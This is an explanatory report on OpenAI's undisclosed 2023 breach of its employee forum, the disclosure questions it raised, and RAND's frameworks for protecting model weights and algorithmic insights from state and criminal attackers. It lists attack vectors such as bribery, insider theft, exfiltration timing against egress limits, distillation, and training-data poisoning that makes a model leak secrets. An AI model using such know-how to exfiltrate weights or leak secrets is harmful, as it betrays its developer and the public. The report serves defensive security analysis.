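# OpenAI's undisclosed 2023 breach and the dispute over its security against state espionage

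## What an AI company has to protect, and from whom

In early 2023 an intruder broke into the internal messaging systems of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and copied material from employees' discussions. OpenAI told its staff and board about the breach but not the public or the police, and it became public only when the New York Times reported it in July 2024. In April 2024 the company had dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher who had warned the board that OpenAI's security was too weak to keep out foreign states. He and OpenAI give different reasons for the dismissal. Both episodes bear on whether a commercial AI company can protect its most valuable secrets from a government trying to steal them. The public record on both is thin, and much of it comes from only one party's account.

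OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4, then its most capable model, in March 2023. RAND (2024), an American nonprofit research organisation, cites a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4 and an estimate that the finished model takes up terabytes of storage. Anyone who copied that file would have had the model without paying to train it.

### Weights, insights and everything else

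A language model is a very large calculation with a very large number of adjustable values. Training repeatedly runs text through the calculation and adjusts these values to improve the output. The final values are called the model weights, and anyone who has the file containing them can run the model without its developer.

A rival that wants to reproduce a model's weights without stealing them needs the computing power, training data and techniques that went into the original. According to RAND, a thief with a copy needs only enough computing power to run the model and its architecture, the layout into which the weights fit. RAND put the cost of that computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word). The thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights themselves.

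The developer cannot recall a stolen copy of the weights. Normally the weights stay on the developer's servers and customers receive only the model's answers, so the developer can refuse requests, watch for abuse, close accounts or withdraw the model. None of these controls works on a file on somebody else's machine. The thief can easily duplicate the file, and the owner may not notice the theft because the original is still in place. Retraining the original does not affect the stolen copy, though the copy becomes less valuable as newer models overtake it. RAND counted one known case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its day had leaked irreversibly. The cases it cites involve Meta and the French company Mistral.

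Algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that make AI models better or cheaper to train, are a different kind of secret from model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), explains that a thief can use a stolen weight file immediately, while a stolen insight provides no model but can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, provided the thief has the computers, data and engineers to apply it. The report's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method of tuning a model on people's ratings of its answers. A rival who had obtained the core of this method before publication would not have had a model to run straight away, but would have had an advantage in training each later generation.

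Source code lies somewhere between the two. It consists of the programs that train and serve a model, and it holds many insights in executable form but not the trained numbers. It is also hard to confine. RAND made this point about architecture in particular: many researchers and engineers need the description for their daily work, and it is short enough for one of them to memorize. Training data is less exclusively the company's own, since much of it comes from public websites or commercial suppliers.

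Finally, customer data consists of the questions, documents and account details that users provide. Its loss can seriously harm those users but teaches a competitor little about how to build a model. Customer data, insights and weights are often kept in separate systems, so an intruder may reach one without reaching the others. Even if a company announces that it lost no customer data, an intruder may have taken its insights or weights.

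### Thirty-eight ways in

How much protection is enough depends on who is trying to get in. The RAND report already cited, *Securing AI Model Weights* by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024), provides terms for discussing this. It draws on interviews with 32 experts, including eight senior security staff at frontier AI companies (those building the most capable models) and six government specialists in information security. It covers only the theft of weights, not of code, data or architecture.

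They began with a list of 38 attack vectors, each a distinct way for an attacker to get closer to the weights, and sorted them into nine categories. Four categories belong to ordinary digital security:

- running unauthorised code on the company's machines
- compromising existing credentials, for instance by tricking an employee into giving up a password
- undermining the access control system itself
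- bypassing that system, for instance by finding a second, less guarded copy of the file

A fifth category covers attacks specific to AI, such as distillation, in which the attacker trains an imitation on the model's answers. The others are hard-to-get access to data or networks (wiretaps, or reading a machine's stray electromagnetic emissions), unauthorised physical access, attacks through suppliers, and human intelligence (bribery, extortion, or planting agents as job applicants). Attackers have used the vast majority of the 38 attack methods against real targets.

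The experts then estimated how likely each attack was to succeed for attackers of different strength, assuming an average technology company with only common defences. Social engineering, as in the password example, has a 40 to 60 percent chance of success even for an amateur. Bribery has a chance of 20 percent or less for a lone hacker, 60 to 80 percent for a crime syndicate and above 80 percent for a top-priority state operation. Almost no attacker except a state could place a candidate in a job.

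Nevo and colleagues describe these numbers as a rough centre of expert opinion, and "success" means only that the attack brought the thief a step nearer to the weights. The experts also agreed much more about weak attackers than about strong ones. The report is inconsistent about how many attacks only states can mount. One chapter counts eight, the summary gives about a dozen, and applying that chapter's rule to the table of scores gives nine. The broad pattern holds despite these problems. A defence that stops criminals can still leave an intelligence service several ways in, of which it often needs only one.

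### Five attackers, five levels

RAND ranks attackers in five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, based on the people, time, money and prior access behind a single operation. It sets a security level for each class, from SL1 to SL5, that should stop attackers in that class. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Whom it should stop | What that attacker can spend on one operation | Some typical measures |
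| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs | One person with some training, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login; regular software updates; a log of who accessed what |
| SL2 | OC2: professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights on servers only, never on laptops; hardware security keys; penetration tests by outsiders |
| SL3 | OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with legitimate access | A few centrally managed copies of the weights; interfaces that prevent staff from reading the file directly; an insider threat programme |
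| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading state services | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | Limits on data output built into hardware; encryption of weights even while in use; a ban on unauthorised devices |
| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, plus infrastructure built over decades | Weights on a completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone; eight independent layers of security |

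An insider threat is the risk that someone with legitimate access steals secrets, leaks them or is forced to hand them over. RAND put insiders in the same class as crime syndicates because the two cost about the same to defend against, though they otherwise have little in common. A disgruntled researcher with no budget or hacking skill may still have a working login. SL2 does not cover this threat, and RAND called insiders one of the biggest risks for a company at that level. The experts broadly agreed that insider threats deserved significant effort.

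This scheme divides operations by foreign states into two classes. The most capable countries can each run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, so these are routine for them. OC5 covers operations against the handful of targets that such a country wants most. Security that is adequate against OC4 may be far too weak against OC5, so a claim that a company can or cannot withstand state espionage means little unless it specifies the class.

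The effort required jumps at SL3. Up to SL2, a company mostly has to apply well-known measures everywhere. At SL3 it has to change how its researchers work, since even authorised staff may no longer open the weights as a file. They can send inputs and receive outputs through a vetted program, run their own code on a machine that releases very little data, or work in a room cut off from every network. RAND noted that popular software for debugging models and studying their internal workings meets none of these conditions because it needs full access to the weights. It suggested that no more than 20 people be able to copy the weights. Some of its interviewees thought weights could not be secure unless authorised access was cut to a few dozen people or fewer, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

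An organisation at SL2 reports severe breaches, or suspected ones, to law enforcement, a measure directly relevant to OpenAI's conduct in 2023. RAND published the SL2 list the year after the breach, so OpenAI could not have broken it, and whether the breach was severe is debatable. But the measure is among the fundamentals, at a level where the experts largely agreed on what to include.

They agreed far less about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold against every attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND is also more cautious about the highest level. It says systems at the first four levels "can likely" thwart their attackers, but describes an SL5 system as one that somebody could plausibly claim would do so.

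As for what companies could achieve in 2024, RAND listed eight urgent steps, including cutting the number of people with access, gathering all copies of the weights into a few monitored systems and starting insider threat programmes. Most were feasible within about a year if companies gave them priority, and frontier companies had not yet carried them out comprehensively. SL5 was "currently not possible". Nobody could protect a model that interacted with the internet from the most capable attackers, and the missing defences might take something like five years to develop and install, probably with help from national security agencies. (What companies have managed since is a separate story.)

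The levels are benchmarks, and RAND presented each list as an estimate of the minimum that a system at that level would need. It said the lists were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. A company could meet every item and still lose the weights through a forgotten copy, so a claim to have reached SL3 is a judgement, by the company or a reviewer it chose, about whether its defences would stop a certain kind of attacker. RAND also did not specify which level a given company should reach, because that depends on what the model can do and whether others can already do the same.

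### Copying a terabyte and copying an idea

The size of model weights is one of the few natural advantages their defender has. Mistral (2026) lists 1.05 trillion parameters for its model Large 4, which anyone may download, and this published size makes it a convenient stand-in for a closed model. If each parameter takes one byte, the file is about 1.05 terabytes, or 8.4 trillion bits. One byte is a realistic assumption, since NVIDIA's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512* describes an eight-bit version of Mistral's previous large model.

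By comparison, a message in which one researcher explains a training method to another might take up 12 kilobytes, roughly 2,000 words of plain text. The table shows how long each takes to leave the network at three speeds. The slowest, 400 kilobytes an hour, is RAND's example of a cap for machines on which researchers run their own code against the weights.

| What leaves | At 1 gigabit a second | At 10 megabits a second | At 400 kilobytes an hour |
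| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The full weights, 1.05 terabytes | 2.3 hours | 9.7 days | About 300 years |
| The weights at four bits each, 525 gigabytes | 1.2 hours | 4.9 days | About 150 years |
| The message, 12 kilobytes | A ten-thousandth of a second | Just under a hundredth of a second | Just under 2 minutes |

The middle row reflects RAND's advice that companies assume a thief will take a smaller version of the model. Models still perform decently when each weight is rounded to four bits, which halves the file in this example. In a model built from many specialised parts, such as Large 4, just a quarter of the weights might carry dangerous capabilities. RAND advised companies to treat the file as at least ten times smaller than it is when setting a limit.

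An egress limit caps or blocks data leaving a protected network. It protects model weights by slowing exfiltration, the unauthorised copying of data out of the organisation, so that there is more time to detect it. A transfer of 2.3 hours fits into one night, but one of 9.7 days has to run through a working week, when whoever monitors the traffic has longer to notice it. At 400 kilobytes an hour, the model would be obsolete long before the copy was complete. RAND suggested that approved researchers might each have a quota of one gigabyte a month, with a ceiling of perhaps 50 accounts. A thief with one account would need nearly 90 years to copy the full file. An intruder who controlled all 50 would need 21 months, or about ten and a half for the four-bit copy, so the number of accounts matters as much as the cap. A network limit also can't stop someone from carrying out a storage drive, which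 is why SL3 includes routine sweeps for unauthorised devices.

RAND's experts disagreed sharply about using output limits to protect model weights. Some thought the limits would be extremely useful and cause almost no disruption, while others thought they would be ineffective and severely damage legitimate work. Output limits can slow the theft of weights, but they cannot slow the theft of ideas. A cap low enough to make stealing the weights take three centuries would still let a 2,000-word message out in less than two minutes, and a colleague who had read the message could repeat the gist over the phone.

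## Early 2023: the break-in and the decision not to disclose it

Almost everything the public knows about the 2023 breach comes from one New York Times article, which SecurityWeek's *Hacker Stole Secrets From OpenAI* (2024) dates to 4 July 2024. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024) is one of the fuller reprints. The Times relied on two people familiar with the incident, who spoke anonymously because the information was sensitive. They said a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems early in 2023 and took details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest technologies, but did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds and houses its AI. If that is right, the hacker obtained algorithmic insights, or at least conversation about them, but not model weights.

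Executives told employees about the break-in at an all-hands meeting in OpenAI's San Francisco offices in April 2023, and also informed the board of directors. The company did not tell the public, the FBI or any other law enforcement agency. Nobody has publicly dated the break-in itself more precisely than "early" 2023.

OpenAI has confirmed part of this on the record. Spokesperson Liz Bourgeois told the Times that the company had addressed the incident and told its board about it before Aschenbrenner joined. In Fox Business' *Hacker accessed OpenAI's internal AI details in 2023 breach* (2024), a spokesperson added that OpenAI had also told employees and had "identified and fixed the underlying security issue". Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked*, received almost the same sentence by email. These confirmations are useful because the Times, as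 it disclosed in its article, was suing OpenAI and Microsoft over copyright when it published the story.

The parts of the story have quite different support:

| Claim | Who supports it |
| --- | --- |
| The incident happened, and the board and employees learned of it in 2023 | OpenAI on the record, and the two anonymous sources |
| OpenAI found and fixed the underlying problem | OpenAI only |
| The hacker took details from the forum but did not reach the systems that build and house the AI | The two anonymous sources |
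| Executives believed the hacker was a private individual | The two anonymous sources |
| OpenAI did not inform the FBI | The Times, without naming a source for this sentence |
| OpenAI did not inform the FBI because of what it believed about the hacker | An inference by other outlets |

The Times wrote that OpenAI executives saw no threat to national security, because of who they thought the hacker was, and that the company had not informed the FBI. It did not say that the first was the reason for the second. Fox Business and Jackson did, and most readers would probably infer the same. The inference is reasonable, but OpenAI has not publicly given that reason.

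### What OpenAI has not published

OpenAI has never released its own account of the incident, and four gaps make it hard to judge how serious the breach was.

- Nobody has explained how the hacker got in. "Underlying security issue" suggests a particular weakness that somebody could repair, but a stolen password, a badly configured service and a flaw in a supplier's software would all fit the phrase.
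- The length of the intrusion is unknown. An hour in the forum and three months in it are very different events, since the longer stay would have let the hacker follow projects as they developed.
- So is the amount taken. "Details" could mean a handful of posts or the whole archive.
- OpenAI has given no evidence for its view of who the hacker was, and has not named anyone.

These gaps also make it harder to verify the most reassuring claim about the breach, that the hacker reached nothing beyond the messaging systems. A company normally establishes this from its logs, which contain only what its systems recorded and kept. OpenAI's logs may have been thorough, but no outside investigator has published an assessment of them.

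The date of the breach is in some doubt. In a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Aschenbrenner said a "major security incident" occurred a few weeks after he wrote his security memo. That conflicts with OpenAI's statement that it had dealt with the breach before he arrived, though he may have meant another incident.

### Whether the law required disclosure

The two sources said executives kept the news from the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. American law in 2023 made a fairly similar distinction.

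Every US state had a breach-notice law by then, and California's law applied to businesses operating in the state, including OpenAI. Justia's *2022 California Code* (2022) reproduces the version in force from 1 January 2023. It requires a business to notify a California resident "in the most expedient time possible and without unreasonable delay" if an unauthorised person acquires the resident's unencrypted personal information, or if the business reasonably believes this has happened.

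The definition of personal information is narrow. It covers a username or email address together with the password or security answer that opens an online account. It also covers a person's name together with a Social Security, driving licence or passport number, a payment card number along with any code needed to use it, medical or health insurance information, biometric or genetic data, or records from number-plate readers. A discussion of how to train a language model contains none of these, even if it is valuable to a competitor.

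The executives' reported reason does not quite match the statute, though. The law protects California residents, including OpenAI's employees, whether or not they are customers. If somebody had posted a working login and password in the forum, or a colleague's name and Social Security number, OpenAI would have had to notify that person formally. An announcement at a staff meeting might not have been enough. Nothing suggests that the forum held such data, but the absence of customer and partner information does not rule it out.

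The statute did not require a company to call the police either. Law enforcement agencies could delay a notice if it would impede a criminal investigation, and a business that had to notify more than 500 residents also had to send the state's attorney general a sample of the notice. Both provisions applied only when a breach involved personal information that required notice.

Federal rules did not require OpenAI to disclose the break-in. In July 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, adopted a rule requiring public companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, roughly meaning that it would matter to a reasonable investor. The rule did not apply to OpenAI, which had no publicly traded shares, and it came three months after the staff meeting. Congress had passed a law in 2022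 to make operators of critical infrastructure report serious incidents to the government, but the requirement could not take effect until a federal agency completed the detailed rules, which were still unfinished in 2023.

On the reported facts, OpenAI probably broke no disclosure law, but that is little indication of whether the breach mattered. State notice laws are meant to let people change a password or watch a bank account, and the SEC's rule is meant to inform investors. Neither deals with a theft of technical secrets that might eventually harm people with no connection to the company.

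### The bug OpenAI did announce

OpenAI had been much more open about a different failure shortly before the staff meeting. On Monday 20 March 2023 it took ChatGPT offline because some users could see the titles of other people's conversations. Engadget's *OpenAI says a bug leaked sensitive ChatGPT user data* reported that the company published an explanation that Friday.

OpenAI traced the problem to an open-source program that its servers used to fetch user information from Redis, a fast temporary data store. The servers shared a pool of connections to Redis, and each connection handled one request at a time before being reused for someone else's. If a request was interrupted after it was sent but before its answer returned, the answer stayed in the connection, and the next request could pick it up. Usually this caused an error message, but occasionally the leftover data was the right type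 for the next request, and a user saw a stranger's information. At 1 a.m. Pacific time that Monday, OpenAI had inadvertently introduced a server change that made interrupted requests far more common.

The bug may have exposed payment-related information of 1.2 percent of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. This included names, email and payment addresses, card types and expiry dates, and the last four digits of card numbers, but not full card numbers. The first message of a new conversation may also have been visible to another user. OpenAI thought that very few people's data had reached someone else. It contacted the affected users, apologised, and described the fault and its repairs in enough detail for an engineer to follow.

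California's statute probably did not require OpenAI to disclose the lapse, because four digits of a card number do not appear to meet its definition of personal information. OpenAI had nevertheless just published a detailed account of it, which weakens the legal explanation for the company's silence about the break-in. But OpenAI may have owed notices in Europe, where data protection law defines personal data far more broadly. The bug was also already visible, whereas nobody outside the company could see that a hacker had been reading its forum. Users had seen strangers' chat titles and ChatGPT had gone offline, so OpenAI only had to decide how much to explain.

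OpenAI later also publicised an attack on its own staff. Fortune (October 2024) reported that a suspected China-based group called SweetSpecter had posed as a ChatGPT user and emailed employees malware that could take screenshots and steal data. OpenAI said its existing controls had kept the emails from reaching corporate inboxes. The disclosure is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do after another successful intrusion, because this attack failed and the Times had already exposed the earlier breach.

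### "No known ties to a foreign government"

According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reprint, the executives also concluded that the breach did not threaten national security. They believed the hacker was a private individual and knew of no ties to a foreign government. The strength of that conclusion depends on evidence that OpenAI has not released.

Investigators usually try to identify an intruder from the network addresses, tools and accounts the intruder used, the hours of activity, the material searched for, and any message to the victim. OpenAI may have had good grounds for its belief if the hacker wrote to the company to boast or demand money, or used an account that led to a real name. If staff reasoned only that the method looked too crude for a government, the grounds were poor. State services use simple methods when those are enough, and they can rent servers abroad and use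 the same tools as criminals.

The belief is still plausible, because RAND's estimates for social engineering suggest that a lone hacker would not have needed a government's help to get into a messaging system.

But "no known ties" describes what OpenAI knew, and a company sees mainly its own network. It can't examine a suspect's bank payments or private messages, and it has limited information about similar break-ins elsewhere. The FBI can investigate all of these with the right legal authority, but the Times reported that OpenAI did not involve the bureau.

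A private individual can also be working for a state. In 2017 the US Justice Department charged two officers of the FSB, Russia's security service, along with two criminal hackers, over the theft of information about at least 500 million Yahoo accounts. Prosecutors alleged that the officers had protected, directed and paid the hackers. Ilia Kolochenko, a cybersecurity lawyer, told Jackson that "state-backed cybercrime groups and mercenaries are aggressively targeting AI vendors", though the article gives no examples.

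OpenAI's judgement concerned who broke in, but national security depends at least as much on who ended up with the files. Even if the hacker acted alone in early 2023, he could later have sold the material through a broker without learning who the final buyer was, or posted it where anyone could find it. An intelligence service that identified him could have paid him, threatened him or broken into his computer to get it. He could also have sold copies several times, and OpenAI would have had little chance of noticing. No public evidence shows that any of this happened.

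If one private individual had broken into the forum, as the executives believed, a foreign intelligence service with a hundred specialists could presumably get past its defences too. According to Jackson, some employees saw the breach as a sign of a weakness that state-sponsored hackers could exploit later. The Times also reported that the news had left some employees afraid that China or another adversary could steal the technology, and had raised questions about how seriously OpenAI took security.

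### The case for saying nothing

The best defence of OpenAI's decision is that a public notice is meant to help people who have lost something protect themselves, and no outsider is reported to have lost anything in this breach. Members of the public could therefore have done nothing useful with a notice. The employees whose discussions the hacker had read knew about the breach, as did the directors.

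Informing the directors arguably meant more at OpenAI than it would have at an ordinary company, because on paper their job was to look after the public's interest. That spring, Sam Altman, the chief executive, told senators that the board served a nonprofit whose "principal beneficiary is humanity, not OpenAI investors" (Altman, 2023, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*).

Publicity would also have had drawbacks. Other attackers would have learned that OpenAI's messaging systems contained design details and that somebody had already got in, perhaps before the company had finished its repairs. The hacker might also have learned how valuable the stolen information was. ChatGPT had made OpenAI famous only months before, and a private person who had got into the forum by chance may not have known which posts mattered.

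The stolen material did not look especially dangerous, and SecurityWeek called the breach "relatively insignificant". The Times wrote that there was little evidence that the AI of 2024 posed a significant national security risk, citing studies by OpenAI, Anthropic and others that had found it not significantly more dangerous than search engines. Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, told the paper that her company's latest technology would probably not be hugely harmful to society in someone else's hands. If so, forum posts about the models of early 2023 should have been even less harmful.

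Some of this support is weaker than it looks. The Times said the studies were from the past year, so the executives could not have relied on most of them in April 2023. SecurityWeek reached its verdict by assuming that the breach was no worse than OpenAI had told its employees, which outsiders cannot check. Stolen insights would matter most later, and Amodei allowed that a theft might then speed something up for a bad actor, though she called this speculative.

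Still, this is a reasonable case against announcing the breach publicly, but a much weaker one against telling the FBI. The arguments about alerting attackers or alarming the public don't apply to a confidential report. Investigators take up staff time, may ask for sensitive records and might let the news out, but they could also have independently checked the hacker's identity, on which the whole judgement about national security depended. OpenAI has not publicly explained why it decided against this kind of report, which RAND later put on its SL2 list.

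### What OpenAI told the Senate and the White House

In the months after the staff meeting, OpenAI repeatedly described its security in public. On 11 April 2023 it announced a bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws in its systems. On 16 May Altman told a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee that government intervention would be "critical to mitigate the risks of increasingly powerful" AI systems (Fortune, 2023).

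In his written testimony, Altman said that OpenAI maintained "strict internal security controls", regularly had staff and outside firms attack its defences to test them, and was building new controls to protect its core models. He said it shared the weights of its most powerful models only with Microsoft. The security programme, he wrote, took insider threats into account and included controls "to prevent and monitor for model and data exfiltration". OpenAI aimed to make the programme "as transparent as possible", and had an online portal where customers and others could review its controls and audit reports.

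Altman did not mention the breach. That does not make any of these statements false, since a company can have strict controls and still lose some forum posts, and OpenAI may even have discovered the intrusion through its monitoring. But only weeks earlier, executives had told the entire staff that a hacker had taken details of the company's technology, and a senator trying to judge those controls would have wanted to know about it. The omission most undermines the promise of transparency, which evidently covered the company's safeguards but not their failures.

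Altman also wrote that outside customers used the models through an online interface "so the model weights, source code, and other sensitive information stay within OpenAI". This was a fair explanation of how the company sold access. But it is easy to misread as a general assurance that sensitive information had stayed inside OpenAI, which would be false if the Times's sources are right.

Four senators then sent Altman written questions. Altman (2023) replied on 22 June in *Questions for the Record*, which covered copyright, children's safety, legal liability and the testing of models. None of the senators asked whether anyone had broken into OpenAI, and he did not mention the break-in. He supported a licensing system for the most capable future models, under which the government could require developers to "adopt state-of-the-art security and deployment safeguards". He also saw a role for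 voluntary commitments by companies, and his examples included testing before release, content provenance (ways of showing where a piece of content came from), and trust and safety, but not security against theft.

On 21 July 2023, OpenAI and six other companies made voluntary commitments at the White House, including a pledge to invest in cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards to protect unreleased model weights. The commitments were not legally binding and included no promise to tell the government or the public about a break-in. The security pledge was also about weights, while the hacker had reportedly taken employees' discussions of how OpenAI's technology worked, so OpenAI could have kept the pledge and still lost the same kind of material again.

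## How a theft of messages bears on the safety of model weights

Some OpenAI employees saw the 2023 breach as a warning that a foreign state could steal the company's technology. Staff messages describe how a company builds its models, so anyone who copies them may already have some of its algorithmic insights. Messages can also help an intruder break into other systems, possibly including those that hold the model weights. Getting from the forum to the weights would have taken several more steps, and there is no public evidence that the hacker completed them.

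### What a stolen method is worth

According to the RAND report on protecting insights, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published on 20 July 2026, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months among language models evaluated from 2012 to 2023. A rival whose methods are *t* months out of date therefore needs about 2^(t/8) times as much computing power for the same result, which is twice as much after eight months, 2.8 times after a year and eight times after two years.

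This gives a rough estimate of what a head start is worth. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train. If costs rise in proportion to computing power, a rival one year behind OpenAI would have had to spend about $220 million to match it, so OpenAI's methods would have saved the rival about $140 million on that one training run, and more on a larger one.

The forum was probably worth much less than that, because the eight-month rate reflects what the whole field learned, including everything that companies and universities published and a thief could read for free. A forum post is also rarely a complete recipe. But staff discussions may record failed experiments, which published papers usually leave out. When Brass-Gershovich and colleagues coded their interviews and workshop notes, they counted knowing what does not work as part of an insight's value.

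A private hacker without a data centre could profit from such material mainly by selling it. The buyer most likely to benefit would be a company or country that has engineers but is short of computing power. The RAND report cites DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models matched leading American ones on several benchmarks with reportedly a tenth of the computing power and budget, at least partly because of better algorithms. The example shows how much methods can achieve, whatever their origin, but also their limits, since analysts have put DeepSeek's total spending on servers at around $1.6 billion.

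The value of stolen methods also falls quickly. If the computing power needed for a given level of performance kept halving at the same pace after 2023, it is now about one thirty-eighth of what it was three and a half years ago. In that case, most of what OpenAI's staff knew in early 2023 would give a leading developer no advantage today. A few ideas last much longer, such as the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. But any direct harm from the breach probably came mostly in the first year or two, and the public did not know about the breach for much of that time.

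### Forty-four ways to lose an idea

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues based their work on a San Francisco workshop in May 2025, with ten experts in the room and ten more contributing separately, and on follow-up interviews. They list 44 attack vectors. Thirty-eight come from RAND's earlier list for model weights, and the remaining six matter mainly because a secret can be small enough to say aloud or read off a screen:

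- former employees who take their knowledge to a new job
- elicitation, in which someone steers a friendly conversation towards a secret
- watching or listening from outside the building
- hidden cameras or microphones inside it
- reading a screen over somebody's shoulder
- poisoned training data that later causes a model to release secrets

The RAND report cites a 2016 experiment at 46 companies in which hired testers tried to pick up sensitive information just by looking around the office, including at screens and desks. They succeeded in 91 percent of attempts, and about half of all attempts succeeded in less than 15 minutes.

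The experts rated human intelligence, and the exploitation of other weaknesses in a company's staff and procedures, as highly feasible for every class of attacker from OC1 to OC5. An amateur can befriend a researcher at a conference, trick an employee into revealing a password or talk to someone who has just left the company, but can't necessarily do everything a spy agency can, such as planting an agent on the staff.

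The ratings are best treated as a rough guide. The experts gave yes-or-no judgements, which the researchers combined into a five-point scale. The report refers readers to an appendix for the full scores, but that appendix covers a different subject. Three of the participants specialised in human intelligence attacks and only one in AI research, which may have influenced which threats ranked highest. Still, the main finding does not depend on exact scores, because people carry insights in their heads and can pass them on in conversation.

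The 2023 breach fits one of the older entries on the list, "additional (less secure) copies of sensitive data". The report's examples include email attachments and chat logs. Employees may explain code to each other in a chat channel even when the company guards the code itself carefully.

### Five levels for protecting ideas

Like RAND's security levels for model weights, its insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) are cumulative and based on the same five classes of attacker. Each ISL builds on the measures for protecting weights at the level with the same number.

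| Level | Whom it should stop | Main measures added for insights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ISL1 | Amateurs | Test versions of models kept off the open internet; software that detects intruders on laptops and networks |
| ISL2 | Professional opportunists | Sensitive research shared only with teams that need it; encrypted devices; access by job role; formal exit procedures for leavers |
| ISL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Documented compartments with code names; alerts on unusual transfers between them; no personal devices or USB drives for research; screening of new staff |
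| ISL4 | Standard operations by leading state services | Separate encryption keys for each compartment; key systems cut off from the internet; two-person access to the most sensitive material; travel rules |
| ISL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Staff confined to one top compartment; government-style clearance; no remote work; possibly living quarters on site |

A company can guard its weights by keeping them on a few servers, but its insights are spread over code, documents, conversations and memories. To protect the insights, it has to limit how much any one person or machine can give away. It does this mainly through compartmentalisation, which means giving each employee access only to the secrets their own work needs.

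Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary company where one team has found a way to train models much more cheaply. Dr Chen, who works on training data in another team, needs to know how the recipe depends on the data. If the company doesn't compartmentalize information, a colleague pastes the full recipe into a Slack channel that dozens of people can see, and she downloads it to her laptop. Anyone who takes over the account of someone in that channel gets an insight worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

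At ISL1 the company encrypts and logs its messages and keeps the recipe in a central store, but any employee's login still opens the store. At ISL2 Dr Chen has to ask her manager, and the other team sends her a summary that leaves out the recipe. Managers have to insist on this, but it requires no new technology. At ISL3 a cleared researcher writes the summary and sends it through a monitored channel, and the company's software flags the transfer because the two compartments have never exchanged anything.

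The higher levels are meant to protect against an attacker who has already taken over everything on Dr Chen's side. At ISL4, her team's systems hold no key that can decrypt the other team's files, and a unique mark in her copy of the summary would identify that copy if it leaked. At ISL5, she doesn't know who works in the other compartment. Her request goes through an administrative office, and two people carry the answer across on a controlled storage device.

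All this slows research. Suppose compartments meant that a company took 12 months, rather than eight, to halve the computing power needed for a given result. After two years it would have achieved two halvings instead of three and would need twice the computing power for the same result. It would have lost as much ground as if a rival had stolen eight months of its work. A company that learns mainly through open discussion could therefore lose more to strict compartments than to an occasional leak.

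RAND's experts agreed that compartmentalisation was fundamental, and few disputed that strong security was needed or that it was expensive. They disagreed about whether the protection was worth the cost at a particular company. Most of those with an intelligence background considered physical measures such as shielded rooms essential, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted them. The report leaves each company to choose its own security level.

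### Where stolen messages have led

Messages can contain passwords, the names of internal systems, and clues about which employees have access to what. Two cases at other companies show how much the usefulness of stolen messages to a thief can vary.

In late November 2023 a Russian state-sponsored group, which Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard, got into one of Microsoft's old test accounts by guessing passwords across many accounts. According to Microsoft (2024), the group used that account's permissions to reach a very small percentage of corporate email accounts, including those of senior leaders and of cybersecurity and legal staff. It copied some emails and attachments, and at first seemed to be looking for what Microsoft knew about the group. Microsoft detected the intrusion on 12 January 2024 and announced it a week later. The company said at the time that it had no evidence of access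 to customers' environments, production systems, source code or AI systems.

By March Microsoft (2024) had to revise part of that statement. The group was using information from the stolen emails to gain, or try to gain, further access, and had reached some source code and internal systems. Some of the emails contained secrets shared between customers and Microsoft. CSIAC's *ED 24-02*, a US government notice about an emergency directive, specifies that these included login details, which the group was using to access, or try to access, customers' systems. Microsoft also reported that some parts of the attack, such as the password guessing, had increased as much as tenfold in February. It still had no evidence that its hosted customer-facing systems had been breached.

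The case bears directly on OpenAI because, by Altman's account to the Senate, Microsoft also held the weights of OpenAI's most powerful models, so their safety depended on Microsoft's defences as well as OpenAI's own. Microsoft's January statement listed AI systems among the things the group had apparently not reached, but its March update did not mention them. No public evidence suggests that the group got near OpenAI's weights, but a state service did use stolen messages to get further into a company that held them.

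It also shows how quickly a first assurance can go out of date. Microsoft's January statement appeared to report honestly what investigators had found by then, but it was incomplete. The assurance that the hacker did not get into OpenAI's AI systems has lasted longer, since the Times's sources still gave it more than a year after the staff meeting.

The Disney case began in early 2024, when Ryan Mitchell Kramer, a Californian, posted malware online disguised as a program for generating AI art. A Disney employee downloaded it onto a personal computer. Kramer found the employee's stored passwords, used them to enter Disney's Slack, and in May 2024 copied about 1.1 terabytes from thousands of channels, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Santa Clarita Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to Hacking Disney Employee’s Computer*. In July he contacted the employee under the name of NullBulge, a supposed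 Russia-based hacktivist group, and threatened to publish the data. When the employee did not respond, he published it, along with the employee's bank, medical and personal information. MyNewsLA reported in 2026 that a judge had sentenced him to 15 months in prison.

In this case, Kramer used passwords to get the messages. The U.S. Attorney's Office does not say that he used the messages to gain further access. Others might have done so after he published them, since he announced, according to SecurityWeek, that the data included login credentials and source code. That was his own claim about what he stole, so it is weaker evidence than his plea agreement.

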